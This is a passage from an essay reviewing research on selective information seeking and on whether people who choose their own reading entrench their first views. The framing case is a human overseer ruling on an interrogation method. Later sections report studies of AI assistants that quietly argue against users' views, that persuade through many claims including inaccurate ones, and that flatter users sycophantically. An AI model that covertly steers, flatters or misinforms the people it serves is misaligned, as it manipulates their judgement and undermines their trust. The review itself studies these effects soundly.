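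Choosers with a bonus at stake were 25 per cent less likely than those without one to stop at any given draw when black balls were ahead, and 15 per cent more likely to stop when white balls were ahead. The difference was largest among participants who had to draw at least one ball. After a white first ball, when x was still more likely than not to hurt someone, 21 per cent of those with a bonus at stake stopped immediately, compared with 3 per cent of those without.

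Surprisingly, this did little measurable harm. Choosers with a bonus at stake hurt the other participant in 32 per cent of cases, compared with 27 per cent for choosers without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chen and Heese estimated that the first group's rate would have been 38 per cent if they had wanted the bonus just as much but had stopped drawing where the second group did. Looking for good news seems to have reduced the harm, because choosers who didn't like the evidence kept collecting it, and some became sure enough that x was harmful to give up the bonus.

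This depends on how little the disinterested choosers looked. They drew a median of five balls, which left plenty for a motivated chooser to learn. A person who stops at the first good news can only do worse than someone who draws until she is certain. The screen also helped participants update correctly, and someone who updates correctly can't guarantee the answer she wants by stopping when satisfied. The overseer has no such help, and she may both stop early and dismiss the reports she dislikes.

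More time to think might not help the overseer. Hutmacher, Altenmüller and Winter (2025) suggest in *Cure or curse?* that the effect of careful thought depends on what she wants. It should reduce her bias if she mainly wants to be right, but give her better objections to other answers if she mainly wants a particular one. They know of no study that has properly tested this, but it would explain why earlier research on careful thinking has had mixed results.

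### Convenient principles

Besides learning the facts about what a choice does, an overseer has to decide which moral principle applies, and much of her reading will be argument about that. Spiekermann thinks people can bend their beliefs about norms in the same self-serving way, and cites as an example an experiment by Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez. One participant proposed how to divide $10 with another, who could reject the proposal and leave both with nothing. The proposer could offer an equal split, keep $8, or let a coin toss decide between those two divisions. Eighty-one per cent of proposers thought the coin toss was fair, but only 51 per cent of receivers did. Proposers also guessed that 76 per cent of receivers would find it fair.

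People on each side tended to accept the principle that favoured them, and the proposers thought that the other side mostly agreed with them. This is only indirect evidence about reading, because nobody in the experiment chose which arguments to hear. But a proposer confident that everyone accepts the coin toss has little reason to look for arguments against it.

### Good reasons to leave a report unopened

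Not everyone who avoids information wants to behave badly. *Information Avoidance* (2017), a survey by the economists Russell Golman, David Hagmann and George Loewenstein, lists many motives. People avoid information that would make them anxious or disappointed, or make them regret a past decision. They also do it to protect their optimism or a belief in which they have invested a lot, to stay motivated, to resist a temptation, or to escape responsibility. A person who declines a genetic test for an untreatable disease may spare herself years of dread, and she gives up nothing useful if the result wouldn't change her plans.

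Some of these motives could justify an overseer in skipping material. She doesn't need a fifth account of the same interrogation, and she may be right to avoid an essay engineered to overwhelm her judgement. Distress is a harder case. Shah's point about waterboarding was that a person may decline a painful experience even though it matters to the ruling, and photographs of a detainee's injuries raise a milder form of the same problem. She could ask her assistant for a written summary instead, but then a curator would again be choosing what she learns.

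She has to judge whether something is useless or manipulative before she reads it, which is when the answer she wants can most easily affect her judgement. The wiggle-room game is informative because these justifications hardly apply to it. The hidden fact is short, true and relevant, and nobody would find it traumatic.

Ignorance can also serve a moral purpose. Grossman and Hua cite two studies in which some people avoided payoff information to commit themselves to helping others. Similarly, an overseer who has resolved never to permit torture might refuse to hear how many attacks it could prevent, because she fears she would be tempted to allow it. Grossman and Hua describe such cases as rare and say that small changes in wording or incentives often eliminate them.

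Vu and Leib estimate that about 40 per cent of people seek out the consequences of their choice and then act on them for the other person's benefit, roughly as many as choose not to know. Christiano's hope that people will use their freedom to correct themselves is therefore realistic for many of them.

### When somebody else bears the cost

The chooser in the original game has to give up some of her own money to be generous, but an overseer usually doesn't. If she permits the interrogation method, detainees suffer, and if she forbids it, other people may die in an attack that it would have prevented. Her salary is the same either way. In this respect she is more like the participants with no bonus at stake.

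Participants with no stake in the outcome looked more, but not always enough. When Chen and Heese let people skip the draws, 7 per cent of the disinterested choosers drew nothing, compared with 15 per cent of those who could earn the bonus. In Exley and Kessler's experiments, most of the avoidance remained when the chooser had no stake. The disinterested choosers in Bonn still hurt another person 27 per cent of the time, although they could have drawn a hundred balls in half a minute and been almost certain of the right answer. Only seven of them kept drawing until the screen showed certainty, and none of those seven hurt anyone.

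An overseer without a stake is therefore less likely to avoid the doctor's report to have an excuse, and more likely to stop reading because she feels sure enough. Requiring her to read a minimum amount would prevent this fairly well, but it would help less with an overseer who is looking for a particular answer.

An overseer who bears none of the cost may also have an interest in the answer. She may have defended the method in public, or authorised it last year. An experiment by James Konow, which Spiekermann describes, suggests that such an interest can outlast the gain that created it. Participants each stuffed ten envelopes. Konow credited choosers with 55 to 75 cents per envelope and their partners with 25 to 45, and told everyone the difference was arbitrary. When the choosers divided the joint earnings, they kept 59 per cent on average. They then divided money between two strangers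 who had worked at the same two rates. The choosers had nothing to gain from this division, but on average they gave more to the better-paid stranger. People who had only divided money between strangers split it equally.

Spiekermann concedes that the choosers may have identified with the stranger who resembled them, but he thinks it more likely that they had convinced themselves of a principle while they were profiting from it. If so, an overseer who authorised the method last year is a worse judge of it than a newcomer, even though neither gains from this year's decision.

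## Experiments that compare self-chosen with assigned reading

Even an overseer with no past decision to defend can bias what she reads through her choice of search terms. If she suspects that the interrogation method works, she may search for its successes without meaning to favour them, and the results will lean the same way. To measure how much this matters, researchers have to compare people who search as they like with similar people who are given their material. Most studies of selective exposure did not make this comparison, because they ended once participants had chosen what to read.

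### What people type

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, report 21 studies with 9,906 people. Many of the studies are about directionally narrow queries, which are search terms that lean toward one answer. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics and wrote search terms to learn more. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis judged which way each term leaned. In six other studies, the researchers randomly assigned 1,658 people to run one of two opposing Google searches, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", and then asked for their opinions.

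| Topic | Search terms that leaned one way | Correlation between belief and lean of search | Gap in belief after opposite searches (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health effects of caffeine | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 |
| Future petrol prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 |
| Economic effect of coronavirus | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Social effect of bitcoin | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 |

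Most people wrote neutral searches, and their beliefs only weakly predicted the wording. But one-sided searches had a large effect on the people who ran them (*d* = 1.08). The average person who looked up caffeine's benefits ended up more favourable to it than about 86 per cent of those who looked up its risks. The difference came from the results rather than the wording itself, since the beliefs of 251 other people didn't differ when they saw identical results under three different search terms.

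The effect can also extend to behaviour. In a study of 346 students in the Netherlands, 52 per cent of those assigned to search for caffeine's benefits took home a caffeinated drink instead of a decaffeinated one, compared with 36 per cent of those assigned to search for its risks.

Few people seem to search narrowly on purpose. In the studies that asked, between 5 and 11 per cent of participants said they had worded their search to confirm their beliefs, and the results held without them. In one of these studies, 713 people each named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. The correlation between belief and search wording was 0.34, and it fell only to 0.31 when Leung and Urminsky left out the people who said they wanted confirmation. People may not know their own motives, but an overseer who sincerely wants the truth could evidently still word her searches in favour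 of her first view.

The problem persisted when people read chatbot answers. Another 774 people read an answer from ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of OpenAI's assistant, to one of two opposing queries. The two groups' beliefs about petrol prices, crime and nuclear energy then differed by about half a standard deviation, even though the answers acknowledged the other side. Oleg Urminsky, interviewed in Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), said that a small caveat at the end of an answer doesn't seem to be enough, and that people may respond to the relative weight of the evidence on each side.

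### One search, chosen or imposed

Study 4 in the series comes closest to measuring entrenchment directly. Leung and Urminsky asked 751 people to rate caffeine's effects on health and to write a search term. About half then searched with their own term, while the rest had to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Everyone then rated caffeine again.

Each extra point on the first rating predicted 0.64 of a point on the second among people who ran their own search, and 0.55 among those given the imposed search. So two people who start four points apart would end about 2.6 points apart after their own searches and 2.2 after the imposed one. Entrenchment, the difference between 0.64 and 0.55, is 0.09. The regression that tests this difference directly estimates it at 0.14 (*p* = 0.029). If the imposed search made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about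 3% of the time, so the effect is probably real, but it is small.

Most of the link between people's first and later beliefs remained when the search was assigned, and not all of that link is bias. Someone who has drunk coffee for twenty years already has evidence about it, which one page of search results shouldn't erase. People may also want to answer consistently when a researcher asks the same question twice in a few minutes.

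Participants in the imposed search could not word the query, but they could still choose which results to open and when to stop, so a fixed set of articles might have weakened the link further. Caffeine is also a mild subject, which Leung and Urminsky chose partly because people's views about it can change. They expect broader results to have less effect where people resist changing their minds, as they probably do on the interrogation question.

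They also tested, in a study of 130 people, whether searchers could correct the problem themselves. Half ran a second search of their own before giving a final opinion. The correlation between first and final beliefs was 0.73 for them and 0.58 for people who had searched once. The difference may be due to chance, but there was no sign that a second search reduced the influence of people's first views.

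Prompting people to reflect on their search worked better. The researchers assigned 431 people to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, and the two groups ended 1.67 points apart. When participants first had to consider how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs, the gap was 0.87 points. The prompt removed about half of the effect of a narrow search, but somebody had to supply it at the right moment.

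The remaining studies let people write their own queries but changed the results or answers they received. In one, 770 people used a search engine built by the researchers to look up how thinking abilities change with age. Some saw the results for their own search terms, and others saw a mixture of positive and negative pages. The second group ended with a more favourable view of ageing (3.88 compared with 3.28). A chatbot instructed to give balanced answers had a similar effect in a study of 793 people. The average was 3.98 with that chatbot and 3.40 with one instructed to be relevant and accurate. Participants found the broader material just as useful and relevant.

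These are changes in average opinion, though, and an average can rise while people who began on opposite sides stay just as far apart. The studies therefore show that whoever controls the breadth of the results can change readers' opinions, but they don't show that broad results make readers rely less on their prior opinions, for which the evidence comes from Study 4.

In another study with the custom engine, people who saw the results of their own searches ended up about as negative about caffeine as those who saw only results about its risks. Choosing their own searches can evidently push people with different starting views in the same direction, if the most natural way to search a subject is to look for what is wrong with it. An overseer might likewise start by searching for "torture" and find mostly arguments for a ban, whichever way she leaned.

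### When choosing one's own evidence helps

People can also learn better when they choose their own evidence. In *Is it better to select or to receive?*, Markant and Gureckis (2014) asked people to work out which of two channels a television antenna would receive. The answer depended, for example, on whether the antenna was larger than a certain size. Some participants designed antennas and saw which channel each one received, while others saw antennas that a computer had generated at random. Those who designed antennas were better at classifying new ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. MacDonald and Frank (2016) repeated the task with 52 people in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?* and found an advantage of 0.73 standard deviations.

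Learners who choose their own examples can narrow down a rule faster than learners given random ones. Suppose the dividing line lies somewhere between sizes 0 and 100. A learner who always tests the middle of the remaining range will narrow it to less than one unit in seven tests. Seven random examples would leave a range of about 22 units on average. Real participants weren't that efficient, but those who tested antennas closer to the dividing line learned the rule better.

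Good examples don't account for the whole advantage. In a second experiment, MacDonald and Frank gave some people exactly the antennas that another participant had designed, and these people did worse than the designers despite seeing the same data. Markant and Gureckis had proposed that people pick examples that test their current hypothesis, so the examples help them more than they would help someone with a different hypothesis. This is the best experimental argument for letting an overseer choose her own reading, since a list compiled by a knowledgeable colleague could answer the colleague's questions rather than hers.

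MacDonald and Frank split the training into two halves. People who received random examples first and then designed their own did better than people who did the reverse, and the antennas they designed were more informative. An overseer might similarly benefit from reading an assigned introduction before she searches freely.

The antenna task leaves out much of the difficulty the overseer faces. Each antenna produced a clear and correct result, and nobody cared which channel it received. The overseer reads articles by people with their own purposes, and she will not find out after each one whether it was right.

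People can favour their first answer even when all they stand to gain is being right. Kaanders, Sepulveda and colleagues (2022), in *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, briefly showed people two patches of dots and asked which contained more. Participants said how confident they were, looked at the patches again for a few seconds, and answered again. They could see only one patch at a time, so they had to look at both to compare them. Yet the 28 people in the first experiment spent longer on the patch they had already chosen, especially when they were confident. Confidence had the opposite effect in the article-choice experiments that Hart and colleagues combined, perhaps because a patch of dots contains no opposing argument that an unsure person might want to avoid.

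In a second experiment, with 18 people, Kaanders and colleagues let participants control the second look in one session. In the other session, the experimenters controlled it and often showed one patch three times as long as the other. Participants who looked longer at their first choice were more likely to stick with it when they controlled the second look, but the extra time made no difference when the experimenters did. Kaanders and colleagues conclude that biased sampling affects a later choice only if the person choosing also does the sampling.

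Another explanation is that people look longer at whatever they already intend to choose. Their viewing time would then predict their second answer without causing it, and viewing time set by an experimenter wouldn't predict the answer. Kaanders and colleagues reject a version of this explanation. They say lopsided viewing wasn't related to final confidence in the second experiment, but their results section reports that it was.

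Participants changed their minds about equally often in the two sessions and were about equally accurate. Control over the evidence did not noticeably entrench their first answers, though eighteen people are too few to rule out a modest difference.

### Searching for the truth about a false story

Searching can also leave people more wrong than before, even when they had no view to defend. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, showed Americans popular news articles, usually within two or three days of publication, and asked whether they were true. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. In the first of five experiments, the researchers encouraged a random half of about 3,000 people to search online before answering. This raised the share of "true" ratings by 5.7 percentage points among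 articles that the fact-checkers called false or misleading.

In three later experiments, the same people judged whether articles were true before and after searching. In the first, 17.6 per cent of those who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly called it true changed theirs to false. The increase in belief in false articles was about as large three to six months later, when fact-checks had had time to appear.

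In the last experiment, Aslett and colleagues recorded the results that Google returned. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sources, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. The researchers did not assign the results at random, so this comparison can't prove that unreliable sources caused the rise. About 9 per cent of queries repeated the article's headline or web address, and 77 per cent of these returned at least one unreliable source, compared with 21 per cent of other queries.

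For example, one false article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the searches that used the full phrase, 63 per cent returned an unreliable source, while none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" did. The searchers chose what to type, but the phrase came from the publisher. Similarly, an overseer who searches for a phrase from a campaign group's leaflet may let the group choose her next ten articles, even though she formally chooses them herself.

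Searching also made people more willing to believe true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the last, so part of the effect may be that any apparent corroboration makes a story more believable. But searching doesn't always increase belief. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos less credible on average after searching online (1.9, compared with 2.2 before). Both studies help show whether self-directed inquiry makes people more accurate, but neither compared free searching with an assigned set of articles, so they don't show whether it entrenches people's existing views.

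### Access without much appetite

All these people searched because a researcher had asked them to. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what happens when people merely gain the freedom to read. They gave university students in Beijing free tools to bypass China's internet censorship and followed them for 18 months. The 2018 draft counts 1,800 students, including a control group without the tools, and reports that nearly half of those who had the tools never used them. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, gives the sample as about 1,400 and adds that, without further encouragement, fewer than 5 per cent of students used the tools to read foreign news.

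Some students also received four months of encouragement, first newsletters about foreign websites and then news quizzes with small cash prizes. Their reading of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept visiting blocked sites after the prizes stopped. They became more pessimistic about China's economy and more sceptical of its government. Chen and Yang ranked all the students on a combined measure of knowledge, attitudes and plans, and found that access and encouragement had moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

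Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated the value of what they weren't reading. This is also a problem for Christiano's hope that people will choose whatever would improve their views. The students could have read foreign news for free, but most didn't know it was worth their time until someone paid them to try it. The people who paid them also chose which newspapers they should try. "We need to tell people where to look," Yang said in an article from the American Economic Association. An overseer who needs to be told where to look will again depend on a curator.

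People don't always stay with a new source once the assignment ends. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, to watch its rival CNN for up to seven hours a week in September 2020. The viewers learned things that Fox had covered less, and some of their political opinions shifted. After the payments ended, most of them went back to Fox, and the effects had largely faded two months later. The Beijing students may have kept reading because they were discovering sources that their government had blocked, whereas the Fox viewers had always been able to watch CNN.

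Assigned reading can also push people further from the views they are assigned to read. Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018) paid American Twitter users to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from politicians and commentators on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

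The accounts in that experiment showed each person only posts from opponents, many of them professional partisans, and the choice of account depended on the person's party. The experiment therefore didn't test a broad selection, though it is sometimes taken as evidence against any attempt to broaden people's reading. An overseer who leans towards permitting harsh interrogation might react the same way to a month of posts from activists who despise her, yet learn something from a list that she and her opponents both receive.

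### Separating the readers from the article

Viewers of Fox and of MSNBC, a liberal channel, hold different opinions, but this may be because the channels persuade them or because people tune in to channels they already agree with. De Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues (2019), in *Persuading the Enemy*, designed an experiment to separate these two explanations. They asked 7,298 Americans whether they would rather read an article from Fox, MSNBC or the Food Network, a cookery channel. After some unrelated questions, a random half chose an article from one of the three, and the other half received one at random. The Fox and MSNBC articles were about legalising marijuana and were nearly identical, except that the Fox version opposed it and the MSNBC version supported it. Everyone then answered ten questions, which the researchers combined into a scale from 0 (most favourable to legalisation)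 to 1 (most opposed).

Given the choice, 61 per cent of Republicans picked Fox and 12 per cent picked MSNBC, while 45 per cent of Democrats picked MSNBC and 24 per cent picked Fox. People who chose and read the Fox article scored 0.16 higher on the scale than those who chose and read the MSNBC one.

In the random half, reading the Fox article instead of the MSNBC one raised the score by 0.035 among people who preferred Fox. The effect was about 0.04 among people who preferred the Food Network. It was smaller among those who preferred MSNBC and could have been due to chance. So if the Fox readers had read the MSNBC article, the gap would have been about 0.125 instead of 0.16. Roughly a fifth of the gap came from reading different articles, and the rest from differences between the readers.

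The researchers detected no effect of choosing itself. People who picked an article from their preferred outlet had the same average opinions as people who had named that outlet and then received its article by chance. Choice therefore seems to have mattered only because it led people to different articles. This fits poorly with the antenna task, where designers outperformed people who saw identical data. However, the learners in that task were working out a rule over many trials, while these readers saw a single article.

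The caffeine search gives a similar proportion. Imposing the query weakened the link between people's first and later beliefs by 14 to 22 per cent, depending on which of the two estimates of the difference one uses. The measures differ, since one concerns prior beliefs and the other preferred outlets, and neither subject is as serious as interrogation. But both suggest that taking the choice of reading away from an overseer would remove perhaps a fifth of her dependence on where she started, and that the rest would remain, at least after a short change of reading.

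Three months of reading could change that proportion. Suppose every round of reading worked like the caffeine search and the effects multiplied. After four rounds, a one-point difference in starting views would shrink to 0.17 of a point for people who chose their own searches and 0.09 for people given the broad one. Starting views would then matter little in both groups, but nearly twice as much among people who chose their own searches. The study in which people searched twice is evidence against such steady shrinking, because the second search didn't weaken the link to their starting views at all. None of these experiments compared self-chosen reading with a broad selection for longer than a single session.

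## Steering by search engines and AI assistants when the reader asks the questions

An overseer who writes her own queries still needs a search engine or an AI assistant to answer them. Whoever runs that system decides which documents it searches, so if they leave out a doctor's report, no query will find it. They also control the order of the results, the summaries she may read instead of the documents, and the next questions the system suggests. Several teams have tested how much these decisions can influence people who choose for themselves what to read.

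### The order of the results

The best-known experiments are about ranking. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reported five experiments in two countries that ranked search results to favour one election candidate. The biased rankings shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20 per cent or more, and the researchers could disguise the bias so that people showed no awareness of it. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) reported a shift of 39 per cent in three later experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries.

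These percentages are easy to misread, as a later replication shows. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, recruited people with no strong beliefs about artificial intelligence and gave them up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine that listed 30 real web pages. One group saw the pages most favourable to AI first, and another saw the same pages in reverse order. Of the 246 people in these two groups, 124 preferred the favoured view before searching and 155 did afterwards. Epstein and Li call this a 25 per cent increase because they divide the 31 extra people by the original 124, but those 31 are about 13 in every 100 people in the two groups. By Epstein and Li's measure, the shift was 31 per cent for fracking and 18 per cent for whether people are born gay.

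The effect of steering is clearer when the two groups are compared after the search. They started almost level but ended 1.8 points apart on AI and 2.35 on fracking, on a scale from −5 to 5. Everyone could reach the same 30 pages, so the order of the pages alone caused the difference. Order had the same effect on the overseer who read four arguments and stopped once she felt sure.

The experiment excluded people with strong beliefs, so an overseer who already leans one way may be harder to sway. She might also notice the bias, as 38 per cent of the two AI groups did. But Epstein and Li cite an earlier experiment with more than 2,000 people in which the few who noticed the bias shifted further than the rest, perhaps because they had read more of the results. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) reports that the bias of a result list predicted changes in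 opinion only when people clicked through to the articles. A ranking seems to change opinions mainly by influencing which articles people read.

### What Google showed people and what they clicked

In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) studied ordinary Google use, where people type whatever they like and nobody deliberately biases the results for an experiment. During the elections of 2018 and 2020, they asked Americans to install a browser extension that saved the Google results shown on their screens. The researchers also collected records of what people clicked and which sites they visited by any route. They scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats shared its links on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. The table gives the gap on this scale between the average strong Republican and the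 average strong Democrat.

| News sites | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Clicked in Google results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Google showed the two sides similar news, but they then chose to read different news. Differences in what they searched for, and in characteristics such as age, largely explained even the small gap in what Google showed them. *Search engine effects on news consumption*, a 2022 analysis of browsing records, similarly found that news sites drew a more politically mixed audience through Google than without it.

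This is good evidence that Google wasn't entrenching people by tailoring results to their party. It is much weaker evidence about steering, because a ranking that favoured one side for every user would produce no gap between Republicans and Democrats. The scores also describe whole websites, so they can't show the slant of a particular article.

### Search by conversation

An AI assistant writes an answer instead of listing links, which might help a biased reader because she can no longer pick only the articles she likes. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, tested this with 115 Americans who had to research a short essay on universal health care, student debt or cities that shelter undocumented migrants. Some used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. For each topic, every system drew on the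 same balanced collection of 47 documents.

For each person, Sharma and colleagues subtracted the share of queries that leaned against the person's own view from the share that leaned towards it. The difference was 1.5 per cent with the search page, 15 per cent with the chatbot, and 16 per cent when the chatbot gave its sources. They suggest that people talk to a chatbot as they would to a person, and express their opinions as they do so. One participant, for example, complained about greedy colleges before asking the question.

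While the chatbot stayed neutral, these one-sided questions barely moved people's stated attitudes, and their essays were no more one-sided than those of people who used the search page. But when both groups later read one new article on each side, chatbot users preferred the one they agreed with by 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for search-page users.

In a second experiment, 148 more people used a chatbot that either shared or opposed their view. The researchers removed the other side's documents from its index and instructed it to slant its answers. The surplus of agreeing queries was 43 per cent with the agreeing chatbot, 16 per cent with the neutral one and 12 per cent with the opposing one. So the chatbot's answers affected the users' later questions. An AI's earlier answers could likewise influence how an overseer words her later queries, even if she chooses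 them freely.

People who used the agreeing chatbot also moved about a quarter of a point further towards their own side on a six-point scale, though this may be due to chance. They didn't rate it as noticeably more biased than the neutral chatbot, but people did notice when a chatbot opposed them. The neutral group came from the first experiment, so the researchers hadn't randomly assigned everyone at the same time, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference in queries.

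Newer models can slant their answers toward a reader's opinion without being told to. Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, gave six models prompts that stated a belief, for example that abortion is totally justified, and then asked a yes-or-no question about it. The answers tended to follow the stated belief, even on some factual subjects. Two overseers who state opposite beliefs could therefore get different answers to the same question.

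Summaries can also hide disagreement. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *ConSearcher* that AI summaries of online communities tend to blur the differences between members' standpoints. They built a tool that answers from several standpoints and suggests questions that people like the user might ask. The 27 people who tried it learned more and found it more engaging, but the tool raised concerns about too much personalisation. Suggestions based on people like the overseer may well lead her back to what such people already think.

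### Quiet slant and open argument

A curator who wants a particular ruling could have the assistant argue for it, openly or covertly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared the two methods. They built a chatbot and let 3,160 American voters get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against their view.

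The eight weeks of quiet argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The chatbot's quiet arguments had a weak effect partly because they were rare. It brought up basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered the topic. When the chatbot did raise it, it spent a median of 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the topic weren't more persuaded. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* argues that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can cause growing shifts in opinion, but the weekly surveys in this experiment showed no clear growth.

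The one-point result shouldn't reassure an overseer much, because she will bring up interrogation herself, perhaps every day for three months. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues fits her situation better. During the first four weeks, they paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a favourable view of it or a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, so its average user viewed social media more favourably than about 57 per cent of those who got the balanced version. Three weeks later the difference was still 0.101. One task on a topic the user raised had about five times the effect of eight weeks of passing remarks.

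The experiment also provides rare evidence on suggested questions. After five weeks, only a third of the users in the quiet group had encountered the argument. The researchers then put an economics story in everyone's daily digest and added suggested economic topics to the home page, which users were free to ignore. Three weeks later, the share had risen to 60 per cent, an increase that would have taken 11 weeks at the earlier pace. A curator can evidently have considerable influence over what people ask about, even when they choose their own questions.

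Some users sensed the steering. The quiet group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to keep using it, although they trusted it as much as the others. A company might lose customers this way, but an overseer whose employer supplies her assistant may not be able to switch.

An AI that argues openly in a text chat can persuade people more than human experts do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it in a text chat, and rate it again. AI systems moved ratings about 13 points further than a chat on a neutral subject did. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8 points, even though they had chosen the issues and spent hours preparing. In a separate test, people could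 give any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

The advantage seems to come from the quantity of information. The AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, but when the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could barely tell when their partner was making things up. This makes a persuasive assistant hard to distinguish from a diligent one. If the overseer asks whether the interrogation method works and gets thirty facts in favour of it, she may feel well informed.

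When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. But an overseer who keeps consulting her assistant until the day she rules leaves no time for the effect to fade.

### An assistant that agrees

An assistant with no cause of its own may still bias what the overseer reads by trying to please her. *Sycophancy* is excessive agreement or flattery from an AI system. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than other people did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single exchange with a sycophantic AI made them less willing to take responsibility for a dispute and repair it. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says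 About AI Sycophancy* reports the researchers' explanation that the flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person or that person's perspective. When an overseer is ruling on interrogation, a sycophantic assistant might likewise leave out the detainee's perspective.

Political opinions respond in a similar way. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people talk to chatbots about four political topics. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made attitudes more extreme and certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbot and considered it unbiased, but considered the disagreeable one highly biased. Rathje and colleagues attributed the change in attitudes to one-sided facts and people's enjoyment to validation. Removing the validation would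 therefore make such a chatbot less enjoyable but not much less misleading.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that an agreeable assistant can mislead even a reader who updates by Bayes' rule, if she doesn't know how it picks its examples. They used a puzzle in which people see 2, 4, 6 and guess the rule behind the numbers. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess that they go up in twos. To confirm this guess, an assistant might offer 8, 10, 12.

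Suppose the puzzle uses only the even numbers from 2 to 20. There are 1,000 ordered ways to pick three of them, allowing repeats, but only eight that go up in twos. If she thinks the assistant picked at random from everything the rule allows, then 8, 10, 12 is 125 times more likely under her rule than under the true one, and she should become far more confident in hers. But if the assistant would have offered her a series like that under either rule, it gives her no reason to favor either. If she becomes more confident anyway, she is making the same mistake as the overseer who read three articles that were certain to agree with her, although that overseer at least knew her own search terms.

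In the experiment, 557 people played the game with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Only 5.9 per cent found the rule when the chatbot behaved normally, compared with 29.5 per cent when it took its examples from a random list. A chatbot that deliberately agreed with the person's guess did no better than the default, at 8.4 per cent, while 14.1 per cent succeeded when it was told to pick examples that contradicted the guess. More people dropped out of the random group, which may have inflated its result somewhat. Still, examples chosen without regard to the person's guess helped most, and Sharma's opposing chatbot was a similarly poor remedy for one-sided questions.

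The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). About 1,500 Americans each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how much to invest in shares. They said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to an AI for up to four minutes. The AI was sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Yet compared with deciding alone, talking to it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 per cent had expected the AI to push people apart.

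The researchers' explanation is that even a slanted answer contains information, and that people used to flattery discount it. The AI made people more accurate on questions with a right answer, and its effect was larger among people who use AI at least weekly. When the researchers made the AI even more sycophantic than people were used to, people's views converged less but still didn't diverge.

This fits the other experiments better than it first appears to. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison group had no assistant and read nothing, whereas entrenchment should be judged against how a reader would have decided after broad reading. By that standard, it is more useful to compare the two versions of their AI, and the version that agreed more left people's decisions more dependent on their initial views. Conlon and Schwardmann also note that Rathje and colleagues found no effect from standard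 models, only from models instructed to flatter or to disagree. An overseer with an ordinary assistant would probably end up less attached to her first view than if she had thought about the question alone, but more attached than if the assistant had ignored her view.

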